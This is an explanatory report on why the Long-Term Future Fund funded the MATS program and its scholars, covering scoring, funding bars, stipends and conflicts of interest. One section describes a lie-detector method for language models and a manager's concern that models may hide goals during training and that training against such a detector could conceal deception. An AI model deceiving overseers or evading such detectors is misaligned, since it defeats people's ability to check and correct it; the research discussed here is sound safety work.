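# Why the Long-Term Future Fund paid for SERI MATS and its scholars, and what came of it

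## What are the Long-Term Future Fund and SERI MATS, and how does the fund decide?

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that made small grants, mostly to individuals, for work on catastrophic risks. It opened in 2017 and closed in August 2026. It could pay for work on pandemics or nuclear war, but in its later years most of its grants concerned artificial intelligence, particularly AI alignment, which is research on how to make AI systems reliably do what people want. MATS, which began as SERI MATS, is a program that trains people for that research. It pairs newcomers, called scholars, with experienced researchers who mentor them for several weeks. Between 2022 and 2024 the fund paid part of the program's costs, and it gave many scholars grants to continue working after they finished the program.

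### The fund

The fund belonged to EA Funds, a group of donor-financed funds rooted in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. A small team of fund managers chose the grants. The fund publishes payout reports, which are public accounts of its grants in a period. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the first of two that cover the MATS grants, lists four permanent managers (Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, Linchuan Zhang, Oliver Habryka and Caleb Parikh) and five guest managers.

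Most managers worked for the fund part-time. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), by the Long-Term Future Fund, explains that the fund wanted to rely on people who spent most of their week on the kind of work applicants proposed to do. But when the fund advertised for a full-time chair in 2023, it admitted that part-time managers found it hard to plan or move quickly and rarely had time to give grantees detailed feedback. The workload had also grown. Bergal recalled in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that in 2020 the fund ran three rounds a year with about 50 applications in each. By early 2023 it was receiving 90 a month.

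The second payout report, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), takes up where the first one stops.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants paid out | 327 | 141 |
| Amount paid out | $12.16 million | $5.36 million |
| Acceptance rate, all applications | 37.4% | 19.3% |
| Acceptance rate, without desk rejections | 50.0% | 23.7% |

The average grant was about $37,000 in the first period and $38,000 in the second, while the pace fell from about 20 grants a month to 13. Grants in the second report range from $500 for a student's laptop to $275,000 for an interpretability research platform, and a typical one is a stipend for a few months of research or study. Some are upskilling grants, which pay a person to learn the skills for a field, regardless of what research results. When announcing a successor fund, EA Funds (2026) put the old fund's lifetime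 total at more than 820 grants and just under $35 million, so the two periods account for about half of its spending.

Open Philanthropy, a large funder that now calls itself Coefficient Giving, supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022, and Bergal worked there while she chaired the fund. In 2023 the two organisations reduced their ties. Open Philanthropy stopped giving directly and instead offered to match small donors two to one, up to $3.5 million. Open Philanthropy was also the main backer of MATS, so although the fund made its own decisions about grants to MATS scholars, those grants came partly from the same funder's money.

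### The program

MATS stands for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, and SERI for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, the program's partner in its first years. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, another nonprofit, was the program's legal and financial host until 2024, when MATS became an independent charity.

Scholars apply to work with particular mentors and join the main program if one of those mentors accepts them. They work full-time on a research project, meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and get help from a research manager on the MATS staff. Halfway through, they traditionally submit a research plan, and at the end they present their results at a symposium. Those who show promise can apply for the extension phase, in which they continue their research for some months, usually still with a mentor.

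MATS's *Summer 2022* page describes the first full-scale cohort, which had 31 scholars and 7 mentors and spent five weeks online, then eight in Berkeley. The summer 2025 cohort had 98 scholars and 57 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2025* page. On its *Summer 2026* page, MATS announced a cohort of 120 scholars and 100 mentors, its largest up to then. The main program now lasts 10 to 12 weeks. The most recent cohort, which finished on 4 December 2026, was the first to run in autumn, as MATS moved to three cohorts a year.

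MATS now arranges the funding for its extension itself. It provides $7,680 a month for stipend and housing and $8,000 a month for computing, for six months by default, with the option of another six. It accepts roughly 80% of those who apply. In the years covered by the two payout reports, many scholars instead applied individually to the Long-Term Future Fund for a stipend, and a fund manager had to judge each application.

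MATS's main funders are Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, the foundation of Coefficient Giving's main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. They gave about $20.0 million of the roughly $20.9 million in cash donations that MATS's *Financial Transparency* page lists for 2025. MATS's donations that year exceeded what the Long-Term Future Fund paid to all its grantees in both periods together. The lists for 2024 and 2025 show no gift from the fund, whose $316,000 for the program dates from June 2022, when MATS was small.

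### From application to decision

The Long-Term Future Fund explained to its donors how it decided on grants in *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023), a post by Zhang and Parikh. Managers first screened applications quickly, and in the second period they turned down 153 of 825 at this stage ("desk rejection"). Each remaining application went to one manager, the principal investigator, who weighed the possible benefits, drawbacks and cost and gave a score from −5 to +5. Other managers could then add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average score exceeded the funding bar.

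Managers mainly wanted to know whether an application would clear the bar, so they scored carefully near the bar and loosely elsewhere. A 4 did not mean that they expected twice as much good per dollar as from a 2. They seldom wrote out calculations, and one manager guessed that 5 to 20% of evaluations included an explicit estimate of costs and benefits. Another preferred to compare an application with an imagined grant that was only just worth making. If the application cost three times as much as that grant, the manager would ask whether three such grants would do more good.

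Averaging scores means that one manager's enthusiasm can make up for low scores from the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bar is 2.5. An application that gets 5 from one manager and 1.5 from two others averages 2.67 and passes. Another that gets 2.4 from all three fails, although nobody disliked it.

Zhang and colleagues write that the fund also leaned towards making a grant when one manager was very excited about it and the others were more neutral. They base this on "hits-based giving", the view that a few great successes produce most of a portfolio's value, and argue that one person's strong excitement is a better sign of a possible hit than mild approval from everyone. Their example is a grant of $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that maintains websites and other infrastructure for the field. The principal investigator strongly supported it, but two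 other managers examined it in detail and were not convinced that it met the bar. Some worried that the group was spreading itself over too many projects, or that newcomers who met the field through its websites would come away unimpressed. The managers voted to approve the grant.

The policy depends on the excited manager's judgement. If that manager has overrated the applicant, the fund makes the grant anyway, and Zhang and colleagues give no figures on whether grants that divided the managers turned out better than grants they all liked. A fund that chooses this way expects many disappointments, so one scholar leaving the field is weak evidence that the grant was a bad decision when the managers made it.

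### The funding bar

The bar moved several times while scholars were applying.

| Period | Bar | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Until November 2022 | 2.0 | |
| November 2022 to July 2023 | 2.5 | Less money in the field for projects on the long-term future |
| August 2023 | 2.9 | The fund itself ran short of cash |
| By the second payout report, in 2024 | About the early-2023 level | Donations and matching money came in |

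The first rise coincided with the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been major donors to this kind of work. Bergal and colleagues calculated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants made earlier in 2022. By July 2023 the fund had less than $1 million in reserve, having spent about $1 million a month that spring, and it put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that had cleared the bar. Zhang and colleagues date the peak to about September 2023, a little after the figure of 2.9, but give no number for it, so the bar may have risen above 2.9.

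In effect, the bar for funding rose when money was scarce. The Long-Term Future Fund estimated that a bar of 2.5 corresponded to a budget of about $5 million over six months, and a bar of 2.0 to about $7.5 million. Zhang described the sort of applicant for whom the difference mattered. A recent graduate of a strong university asks for 6 to 12 months of stipend for a research project. A fairly prominent mentor is excited about the project, but the fund's managers are not. The applicant shows commitment and above-average ability, but nothing exceptional. Zhang thought the median application of this kind would fall just above the old bar of 2.0 and a bit below 2.5.

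Zhang does not mention MATS there, but the description would fit many of its scholars. Someone who received a grant in October 2022 could have been rejected with the same proposal three months later. The acceptance rate fell by about half between the two periods, which also suggests that the fund's standards rose, although the mix of applicants may also have changed. During the second period the fund also became stricter about mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks and a popular specialty among scholars, because other funders and employers had begun to support it.

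### How much to pay

Once a manager had decided that a person was worth funding, the fund's rule of thumb was to offer roughly 70% of what it expected the person to earn in industry for similar work in the same place, especially if the person was new and unproven. Parikh describes the steps in an appendix to the first payout report. The manager estimated the industry salary, took 70% of it and compared the result with the request. If the two were close, the fund paid the requested amount. Otherwise, the manager considered an adjustment, taking the applicant's track record into account, and was more willing to cut high requests than to raise low ones. The fund's chair and the director of EA Funds then reviewed the amount.

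A hypothetical graduate could earn $120,000 a year as a machine learning engineer in the city where the research will take place. Seventy percent of that is $84,000 a year, or $42,000 for six months. The fund would probably leave a request for $45,000 unchanged but cut one for $65,000. Actual grants were often about this size. The second report lists several of $40,000 for six months.

Parikh defends these sums by arguing that many grantees could take well-paid jobs in technology or finance, some of them at more than $400,000 a year in AI companies, and that a grant comes without health insurance, an office or job security. The 30% discount was meant to save money and deter people who mainly wanted an easy income. One reader asked why the fund did not base its grants on academic pay, since so many grantees did academic-style research, and was told that professors also receive prestige and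 tenure, which a fund cannot offer. After FTX collapsed, Habryka, who used the same discount, thought it plausible that the fund should pay much less and accept the loss of some talented people, so that it could better withstand sudden drops in funding.

### Payout reports as evidence

Almost everything public about the fund's reasoning comes from its payout reports, which explain few grants. The first has 15 long write-ups for 327 grants, and the second has 7 for 141. Every other public grant gets a line with a name, amount, date and purpose, and the purpose is usually the applicant's own short description. A line such as "6-month stipend to continue a MATS project" records what the scholar planned to do, but the fund doesn't publish the manager's reasons for agreeing or the score.

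The long write-ups aren't a representative sample either. Zhang warns in a footnote to the second report that the grants they describe probably differ from the fund's average grant, and certainly from its marginal grants, the ones a little extra money would pay for. Zhang chose them because they were interesting and covered a wide range of the fund's work. Donors who wanted to know what an additional donation would fund had to read the posts on the funding bar.

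The fund's public lists don't name every grantee. In the first period, 52 grantees who received a total of $1.41 million asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants. In the second, 13 grantees who received about $530,000 did the same, and another 25 who received about $790,000 appear only as "Anonymous". Together those two groups received about a quarter of the money in the second period. Some of the anonymous entries mention MATS in the description, and others may also be grants to MATS scholars, so a count of MATS grants from the public lists gives a minimum.

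The reports also omit individual applicants whom the fund turned down, who would be the most useful comparison for the grantees. They don't cover the fund's last two years either. In 2026 the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* could give only a guess at the fund's recent spending, because the fund had not published a payout report "in a long time".

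## Why did the fund pay for the program?

The fund made three grants for running MATS, all in 2022, totaling $346,600. Most of that was a $316,000 grant in June for the program's second round, the summer 2022 cohort. That grant was the second-largest on the fund's public list for the period, after $401,537 for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

The two smaller grants went to the program's organisers. In February the fund gave $3,600 to Oliver Zhang (not the fund manager Linchuan Zhang) to run an alignment theory mentorship program with Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher. Oliver Zhang, Hubinger and Victor Warlop had described the program two months earlier in *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* (2021). The program started as a six-week trial in which Hubinger did all the mentoring. In the last phase, each participant wrote a text summarising and extending an existing piece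 of alignment research, usually a forum post. Hubinger used these texts to decide who would go on to original research with a mentor.

Warlop received the third grant, a retroactive $27,000, for managing the first two rounds. The payout report dates it to June 2022, but the fund's grants database dates it to October. October makes more sense, because the second round was due to last until 16 September.

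### Parikh's argument

Asya Bergal evaluated the $316,000 request, but Caleb Parikh publicly explained the decision in the payout report published the following year. Parikh thought MATS was performing "a vital role" in training alignment researchers, and gave four reasons.

Parikh says junior researchers had very few opportunities to try alignment research when MATS began. Many mentorships were informal, and people found them by emailing researchers they didn't know or meeting them at conferences. Parikh doesn't count the alternatives, but the fund itself was paying for some. In late 2021 it gave $305,000 to PIBBSS, a new summer fellowship that matched people from other disciplines with alignment mentors. In June 2022 it gave $60,000 for paid internships in which Oxford students could try supervised safety research. Parikh's claim is plausible for 2021, and a little less so for the month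 in which the fund made its grant to MATS.

Parikh also writes that MATS had many more qualified applicants than places. Ryan Kidd, a co-director of MATS, later put its acceptance rate at about 15% and described many of the people it rejected as very proficient researchers or engineers. Kidd has an obvious interest in the program, but the organisers had already said before the second round that they would rather risk turning away a strong applicant than admit a weak one, because mentors' time was the scarcest resource. That supports Parikh's claim but complicates the case for giving MATS more money, because an extra donation creates an extra place only if it attracts another mentor or lets an existing one take on more people.

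The third reason was that the vast majority of scholars reported a positive experience. Parikh gives no survey figures. Even with figures, this would be weak evidence, since people can enjoy a program without becoming better researchers. Scholars in the second round also received $6,000 for completing the training and a two-week trial project, and $16,000 at the end, plus housing and office space.

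The last reason, that MATS substantially increased the number of mentorship positions, has the best support. Hubinger was the only mentor in the trial, and the second round had seven mentors. *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort* (2022) lists 17 for the third round, 13 of whom had not mentored in the second. *SERI MATS Summer 2023 Cohort* (2023) lists 15 for the fourth, who mentored 60 scholars according to MATS's own evaluation (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023). Some of these mentors might have taken on a student or an assistant without MATS, so the net increase may have been smaller than the totals suggest.

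### Expectation and hindsight

Bergal could not have used all of these reasons in June 2022. The second round's online training began on 6 June, so its scholars had little or no experience to report. The 15 mentors Parikh mentions belong to the summer 2023 cohort. Bergal could have known about the trial, the list of mentors for the second round and perhaps the number of applicants. She could also have considered that the organisers Warlop and Oliver Zhang had worked on hackathons and summer research programs for the Stanford initiative.

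In the same payout report, Linchuan Zhang separates expectation from hindsight when explaining a $200,000 grant to Manifold Markets, a forecasting platform. Zhang reproduces notes from March 2022, then admits in an addendum from June 2023 to having become more confused about the grant's value. Parikh's account of MATS mixes expectation and hindsight, and Bergal's original evaluation isn't public. Bergal named MATS among the grants that stood out to her as "great" in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, but that judgement also dates from 2023.

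Before the MATS grant, two fund managers had cited mentors as a reason for other grants, according to the fund's report on late 2021 by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues. Hubinger wrote that the fund supported PIBBSS mainly because strong mentors wanted to take part, but worried most that participants with little background in AI safety might leave the field afterwards. Oliver Habryka wrote about a $45,000 grant for a nine-month apprenticeship with John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. Habryka knew little about the apprentice, but wanted more people to work with Wentworth.

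Wentworth and Hubinger were two of the seven mentors in the second round of MATS. If Bergal reasoned as her colleagues had a few months earlier, who the mentors were probably mattered a lot to her. Relying on them would have let the fund take a chance on newcomers it had no time to assess one by one.

### Parikh's two reservations

Parikh was "a bit confused" about why more organisations didn't run larger internship programs, with mentors supervising people in-house. If they could do this easily, the field would have less need for MATS. Parikh's best guess was that MATS did the job better than most organisations would at their first attempt, especially in finding accommodation for scholars and building a community among them. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* similarly explains that MATS provides the funding, housing, offices and research management that a mentor would otherwise have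 to arrange. An organisation that wants two interns would have to set all this up for two people, whereas MATS can spread the effort over dozens.

The other reservation was that MATS offered fewer natural routes into a job with a manager. An intern who does well can stay with the organisation, but a scholar finishes the program without an employer. Thomas Larsen, a guest fund manager, thought this mattered because working at an organisation was generally more productive than independent research, though such jobs were hard to get. He gave this view of the two kinds of work when assessing a different applicant in the same payout report.

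Parikh softens this reservation by noting that many scholars had continued with the same mentor or received grants from the fund for independent projects. Those grants kept people in research, but because the fund itself made them, they are weak evidence that the program's graduates could find support elsewhere.

### Would the second round have happened anyway?

Parikh doesn't mention that Open Philanthropy gave much more than the fund. Its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* records three grants for the second round, totaling $1,008,127, so the fund supplied about 24% of what the two funders gave for that round. The table compares their contributions to each of the first four rounds.

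| Round | Open Philanthropy | The fund |
|---|---|---|
| First, from late 2021 | $195,000 | $3,600 |
| Second, summer 2022 | $1,008,127 | $316,000 |
| Third, winter 2022–23 | $3,585,268 | None listed |
| Fourth, summer 2023 | At least $1,240,840 | None listed |

The table leaves out Warlop's retroactive grant, which covered two rounds. It also leaves out $457,380 that Open Philanthropy gave in October 2022, according to *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London*. Conjecture, an alignment company, used that money to host a London extension for what was apparently the second cohort, which had started in Berkeley. Including the $457,380 lowers the fund's share to about 18%, and counting any other donors would lower it further.

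Open Philanthropy had also paid for the trial, giving $195,000 while the fund gave $3,600. For the third round it gave $1,538,000 through AI Safety Support, a nonprofit, and Good Ventures lists another $2,047,268 through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. The fourth round received $1,240,840 through AI Safety Support and a separate grant through the Berkeley organisation. Open Philanthropy's grant pages describe the program briefly but don't explain why it was worth funding, so we can't use them to check Parikh's reasoning independently.

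The second round of MATS would very probably have gone ahead without the fund, perhaps with fewer scholars or a tighter budget. By the time the fund made its decision in June 2022, applications had been closed since 22 May and training was beginning or about to begin. MATS also already had a major funder, Open Philanthropy, which dates its support for the round to April 2022, although it updated the amount in January 2023 and may have promised less at first.

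There is no public budget for the round, so it is harder to establish what the fund's share bought. If the two funders' money covered all the costs and every place cost the same, 24% of a cohort of 31 comes to about seven places. With the London money included, the figure is between five and six. For the same $316,000, the fund could have made eight or nine individual grants of average size. Each would have paid for a few months of work, but without the mentor, the office or the other scholars. Kidd argues that individual grants are the right comparison for a program like MATS, because without it junior researchers would apply for funding, move to a research hub and hope to find a mentor there.

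Those seven places, calculated at average cost, are an upper estimate of what the fund added. Open Philanthropy might have covered the gap if the fund had declined, since it liked the program enough to give more than three times as much for the next round. If so, the fund's grant added no places but left Open Philanthropy with $316,000 for other projects. That money could still have done good, but how much would depend on Open Philanthropy's next-best grant, which Parikh's four reasons don't cover.

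The two budgets also overlapped, because Open Philanthropy provided 45% of the fund's money in 2022. If the same percentage applied to the MATS grant, roughly $142,000 of that grant came from Open Philanthropy, which would then have provided about 87% of the combined total.

### The Conjecture workshop

Parikh discussed this kind of problem in another write-up in the same report. Conjecture received $72,827 for a two-day workshop in Japan with about 40 people, half of them AI researchers and half alignment researchers from the United States and Britain. Parikh knew of very little AI safety outreach to strong academic communities in Asia and approved of the alignment researchers on the invitation list. He also trusted Conjecture to organise the event well, partly because it had helped MATS before.

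Parikh also worried that the workshop might increase the influence of a company whose leadership Parikh had concerns about, and questioned whether Conjecture needed the money. An organisation with flexible funds has a reason to show donors its most attractive project, which it might have paid for anyway. If a donor funds that project, the organisation can spend its own money on something the donor would have liked less.

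Because of these doubts, Parikh treated the grant as about a quarter as cost-effective as it would otherwise have been, but warned that this figure wasn't especially reliable. With that discount, the grant made sense only if the workshop would have been worth funding at a cost of about $291,000, and the fund still paid for it.

Parikh gives no such estimate for MATS. The first doubt has no obvious counterpart there, but the second does, because a wealthier funder had already committed money to the same round. If there was an even chance (an invented number) that Open Philanthropy would have filled the gap, the fund's expected contribution would fall from about seven places to between three and four. Bergal was well placed to make a calculation like this in 2022, but the public account doesn't show whether she did.

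### Overlapping roles

Several people had ties to more than one of the organisations involved. Bergal evaluated a program that her employer, Open Philanthropy, was already funding. The fund disclosed her job, and in both the 2021 report and the later one she stressed that her views were her own. She added that applicants shouldn't treat the fund's decisions as a sign of what Open Philanthropy would do.

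Hubinger's roles at the fund and in MATS overlapped more directly. The 2021 report covers grants that the fund paid between August and December of that year, some of which Hubinger evaluated. Hubinger was also the only mentor in the MATS trial that autumn. Bergal mentions that Hubinger later left the fund but gives no date, so it is unclear whether Hubinger was still a manager when the fund made the $3,600 grant in February 2022 or the $316,000 grant in June.

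Larsen was a MATS scholar before he joined the fund. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Alumni*, a copy of MATS's own page, lists him in the summer 2022 cohort under Wentworth and in the following winter cohort under Nate Soares. He was therefore a scholar in the round that the fund helped pay for. By the time of the 2023 payout report he was a guest manager, and he evaluated a request from a team that had started at MATS. Nothing suggests that he took part in the June 2022 decision.

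The fund had rules for conflicts of interest. Jonas Vollmer, then the executive director of EA Funds, posted a provisional version in the comments on *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers* (2021). It covered any relationship that could seriously bias a manager's judgement, or appear to, including close friendships and close work relationships. A manager with a possible conflict had to tell the chair, who had to tell the executive director. By default, the manager would then stay out of the discussion and the vote, though colleagues could still ask them for information. EA Funds could make an exception if nobody else could judge the application well.

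If these rules still applied in 2022, Hubinger would normally have been expected to recuse himself from the MATS grants because of his work with the organisers. Bergal's position is less clear, because the rules didn't cover managers whose employer funds the same applicant. They also didn't require managers to disclose conflicts or recusals in payout reports, so Parikh's silence on the subject doesn't show who took part in the decision or who recused themselves.

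In a field this small, strict recusal can exclude the people best able to assess a project. When the fund discussed an earlier draft of its rules, it argued that often only one or two managers knew enough to assess a project, and that they were also the most likely to know the applicants. A former manager, however, wrote in a comment on Bergal's *Reflections* that they had left because of other duties but decided not to return after becoming sceptical of a system that moved money mainly "within existing social circles with relatively little supervision". The comment was about the fund in general and did not mention MATS.

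## How did grantmakers judge scholars who asked for more money?

The fund's public lists include 22 grants for work that scholars had begun at MATS. Seven are from the first period and total $461,480. The other 15 are from the second period, in the list that Zhang and colleagues published, and total $457,478. The fund made fewer than half as many grants overall in the second period, so the share of its spending that went to this work rose from about 4% to almost 9%.

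A few of the 22 grants are hard to classify. Keith Wynroe's paid for unfinished projects and more training in mechanistic interpretability, so it was partly an upskilling grant. Hoagy Cunningham and Shashwat Goel may have done some of their proposed work during the program. Three grants outside the 22 helped people prepare for MATS or start there.

| Purpose | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
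|---|---|---|
| Research after the main program | 7 grants, $461,480 | 12 grants, $387,160 |
| Research possibly during the program | None | 2 grants, $47,923 |
| Upskilling after the program | None | 1 grant, $22,395 |
| Preparing for or starting MATS | 1 grant, $4,400 | 2 grants, $26,785 |

The true total is higher, because this count includes only grants whose one-line description mentions MATS. Nicky Pochinkov, David Udell and Quentin Feuillade-Montixi each received a grant in the first period to continue after MATS, then another in the second period whose description doesn't mention the program. Those later grants add $194,854. There may be other scholars whose grant descriptions never mention MATS.

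Grants in the first period were between $6,700 and $8,300 per person per month. In the second, they ranged from about $3,800 to $15,500, excluding one part-time grant. Most descriptions don't separate living costs from computing costs, and the fund based stipends on local industry pay, so a larger grant doesn't mean the managers thought more highly of the scholar.

### Four scholars and a lie detector

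Only one of the 22 grants has its own write-up. That grant, made in March 2023, gave $167,480 to Kaarel Hänni, Kay Kozaronek, Walter Laurito and Georgios Kaklamanos for six months of work, or about $7,000 per person per month. At MATS they had started to extend "Discovering Latent Knowledge", a paper by Collin Burns and colleagues on how to tell whether a language model has the information that a statement is true, even if it writes a false answer.

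When a language model processes a sentence, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Burns and colleagues took pairs of opposite statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and trained a simple detector to convert the activations for each statement into a probability that it is true. They didn't tell the detector which statements were true. Instead, they required the two probabilities in a pair to add up to 1, since exactly one of the statements must be true. The detector could satisfy this rule by answering 0.5 every time, so they also penalised it for being undecided. If the two probabilities are *p* and *q*, the penalty is:

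(*p* + *q* − 1)² + (the smaller of *p* and *q*)²

Answers of 0.9 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The contradictory pair 0.9 and 0.6 gives 0.61. Training pushes the detector towards answers that are both consistent and confident, in the hope that these match the truth.

Thomas Larsen, the guest manager who evaluated the application, asked whether the project would help with alignment if it succeeded and how likely this team was to succeed.

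Larsen had doubts about the first point. He considered it important to find out what a model knows but doesn't reveal, particularly as a defence against models that behave well in training while pursuing other goals. But he expected this method to stop working once developers trained a model against the detector. A company that caught its model deceiving people would therefore have no remedy. It could carry on regardless, or train the model until the warning disappeared, without knowing whether the deception had gone too. He still saw some value in better detection, because a clear warning might help persuade people to stop before they built something more dangerous.

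The team had produced reasonable work at MATS, including the start of a replication of the paper. Their application wasn't very specific, but they had listed possible extensions in a forum post, and Larsen picked out two. One was to study the mechanisms inside the model that produce the activations, which he thought would be hard. The other was to test two statements together to get more constraints. For example, the probability that both are true can't exceed the probability that either one is. Larsen wrote that these ideas "don't seem amazing" but were reasonable to try. He expected most of the benefit to come from looking closely at the results and finding better ideas along the way.

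None of the four had an established research record, although they had published several papers. Strong references from Burns and John Wentworth made Larsen "a lot more excited". Burns knew the method as well as anyone, but also had an obvious interest in seeing people extend it. Wentworth had been Larsen's mentor at MATS. Both may have been right about the team, but Larsen, who was not very impressed by the method or the plan, relied heavily on their opinions. In effect, Larsen recommended a six-month trial costing more than four times the fund's average grant.

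Larsen also liked the idea of teams trying alignment research, though the fund had no general preference for teams. When a reader of the Long-Term Future Fund's August 2023 post on marginal grants asked whether a group had a better chance than its members would separately, a manager replied that it would need a real advantage, such as better mentors. The manager guessed that, if anything, the fund leaned slightly towards individuals. Two months after the team's grant, the fund gave Jonathan Ng $32,650 to continue a MATS project that also extended "Discovering Latent Knowledge", which brought its spending on extensions of that paper to about $200,000.

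Oliver Habryka was also willing to fund research he had doubts about. He disagreed "pretty strongly" with the direction of most of Alexander Turner's alignment research, yet thought the fund's grants to Turner were probably among its best in recent years. Turner had produced more insight than Habryka expected from an approach Habryka had thought fruitless, and Habryka especially wanted to reward work that proved him partly wrong. But the fund had been supporting Turner since 2020, while most scholars had only a few months of alignment research to show, so a manager who doubted a scholar's project had to rely much more on what other people said about the scholar.

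### MATS graduates as a yardstick

By autumn 2023 the managers knew enough scholars to use them as a standard for other applicants. Gabriel Mukobi asked for nine months of tuition for a master's degree in computer science at Stanford, where he planned to do technical research useful for AI governance. He had perfect undergraduate grades, had done alignment internships and had founded Stanford's AI alignment group. Some managers were sceptical of his research plans and unsure how much a master's degree was worth.

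According to Zhang and colleagues, the managers judged Mukobi a better choice than "marginal MATS graduates", meaning those who would only just get a grant. They also made the stronger claim that he was better than the median MATS graduate at finding his own strategic direction and staying motivated. This suggests that they found these qualities lacking in many scholars, who had spent the program on a project with a mentor available and now proposed to work more independently.

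The managers thought a master's student ran less personal risk than an independent researcher, because universities offer more company and more support for mental health. Mukobi already knew Stanford, and the degree would be useful if he later wanted a PhD or a policy job. But he might get less mentoring in alignment than a scholar in the MATS extension. The fund gave him $40,680, about what it often paid for six months of independent research.

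Zhang and colleagues don't mention any particular scholar who lost out to Mukobi. The comparison shows where the managers placed a typical graduate, but not how many graduates they turned down.

### A grant or a job

When Larsen evaluated Joseph Bloom, who asked for $50,000 for six months of research, he explained what he thought a promising newcomer should do instead of taking a grant. Bloom was studying decision transformers, models that learn to choose actions in settings such as simple games, and had already identified some of the internal circuits of one. Larsen thought this topic was useful and neglected. A referee ranked Bloom among the top three participants in ARENA, a course in machine learning engineering for alignment.

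Larsen expected that without the grant Bloom would look for money elsewhere, then for an engineering job at an AI safety organisation such as Redwood Research or Conjecture. Larsen preferred such jobs to independent research, so he encouraged Bloom to apply for them. But he thought Bloom would probably be turned down everywhere, and in that case paying for independent research seemed "great".

The argument depends on how hard the jobs are to get. If Bloom would have found one, the grant might have paid for a less productive version of the same career, but otherwise it kept a capable person in research. Caleb Parikh had a related worry about MATS, which offered few direct routes into a managed job. The jobs don't seem to have become much easier to get since. In 2026, according to *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, organisations couldn't absorb the many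 talented juniors entering the field, because each senior researcher can supervise only a few people well.

The fund took a similar view of AI policy. When a reader asked why it made so few policy grants, it answered that it received few applications and that many applicants were better off in an existing organisation. Policy had enough organisations to take on junior people, but technical safety had only a handful. Independent research was therefore often the option left for technical scholars when no organisation would hire them.

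### Close to the bar

Linchuan Zhang's borderline example was a recent graduate whose mentor liked the project more than the managers did. A stronger record, signs of exceptional talent or more evidence of commitment could improve the graduate's chances. Dishonesty, a tendency to take risky action without consulting others, or even rumours of bad behaviour would count against them.

Suppose two managers give this application 2.3, an invented score within the range that Zhang thought typical. With the mid-2022 bar of 2.0, the application passes if the third manager gives it more than 1.4, so it can pass even if that manager likes it less than the others do. With the early 2023 bar of 2.5, the third manager has to like it somewhat more than the others do and score it above 2.9. With the August 2023 bar of 2.9, the third manager has to support it strongly, with a score above 4.1 out of a maximum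 of 5.

A mentor's enthusiasm is also weaker evidence about a MATS scholar than about another applicant. Mentors choose their scholars, so nearly every scholar has someone senior who believes in them. A manager would learn more from a mentor who ranked several scholars, or from a referee with no stake in the project.

In the same August 2023 post, the Long-Term Future Fund published invented applications based on real ones. Parikh ranked six months of applications by score, he and Zhang picked some at random from each score level, and Zhang combined them to disguise the applicants. The invented applications below are the closest to what a scholar might request.

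| Fund's budget for six months | Bar | Applicant and request |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Far above 2.9 | Highly recommended PhD graduate in theoretical computer science; one year of independent research, $55,000 |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | Researcher with a machine learning PhD; one year on a new approach to interpretability, $120,000 |
| $5 million | 2.5 | Gifted recent master's graduate; nine months on safety evaluations with a senior researcher, $75,000 |
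| $7.5 million | 2.0 | PhD graduate whose earlier upskilling grant had brought no substantial results; one year on a different topic, $85,000 |
| $10 million | Below 2.0 | Junior software engineer; six months of alignment research at a well-known institution, $40,000 |

The master's graduate most resembles a scholar applying for an extension. With the bar at 2.9, the fund could pay for only some of the applications at that level. It had also put many approved grants on hold, and didn't always tell the applicants. One person who applied at the end of April 2023 emailed twice over four months and got no reply until the fund apologised publicly. A scholar whose program had just ended might have had no income during such a wait.

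Parikh and Zhang followed this in November with ten disguised applications that the fund had narrowly rejected. One applicant wanted $50,000 for nine months to build lie detectors for language models, a goal similar to that of Larsen's team. The applicant had two workshop papers, a top-three place in a competition at a leading conference and an earlier grant from the fund that had gone fairly well, though its results weren't in the top 5% for that year. On paper, that record is at least as good as the team's was in March, and the applicant asked for less money per month. The description is partly fictional and leaves out the references, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is consistent with the rise in the fund's bar.

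The fund sometimes offered borderline applicants less than they had asked for. This often failed because a 20% cut could make their other options more attractive. Other applicants might just have applied at the wrong time. By the second payout report, the fund's bar for grants had come down again, and Zhang and colleagues told donors to think of the applications rejected in November as ones the fund would now narrowly accept.

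In 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund published another set of borderline cases without saying which it had accepted. One applicant wanted $60,000 for six months of independent research on detecting deception and on whether language models recognise their own situation. This applicant had already published in major machine learning venues, while Zhang's borderline applicant of 2023 had no comparable record. If these examples are typical, a scholar in 2024 was competing with more accomplished people than in 2023, but a few invented cases can't establish that.

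### A higher bar for interpretability

The fund held scholars in mechanistic interpretability to a stricter standard once other funders and employers had taken up the field, partly because of advances by the fund's own grantees. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a mild to moderate change and say the fund remained broadly optimistic about the field. The fund's money made less difference to a project that someone else would probably pay for, even if the project was just as good as earlier ones. The managers also hoped to encourage work on other approaches.

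This meant two equally able scholars from the same cohort could get different answers because of their topics. It also rested on the assumption that an applicant in a well-funded field could find money elsewhere. A newcomer to such a field can still go without, especially if employers are choosing among many good candidates.

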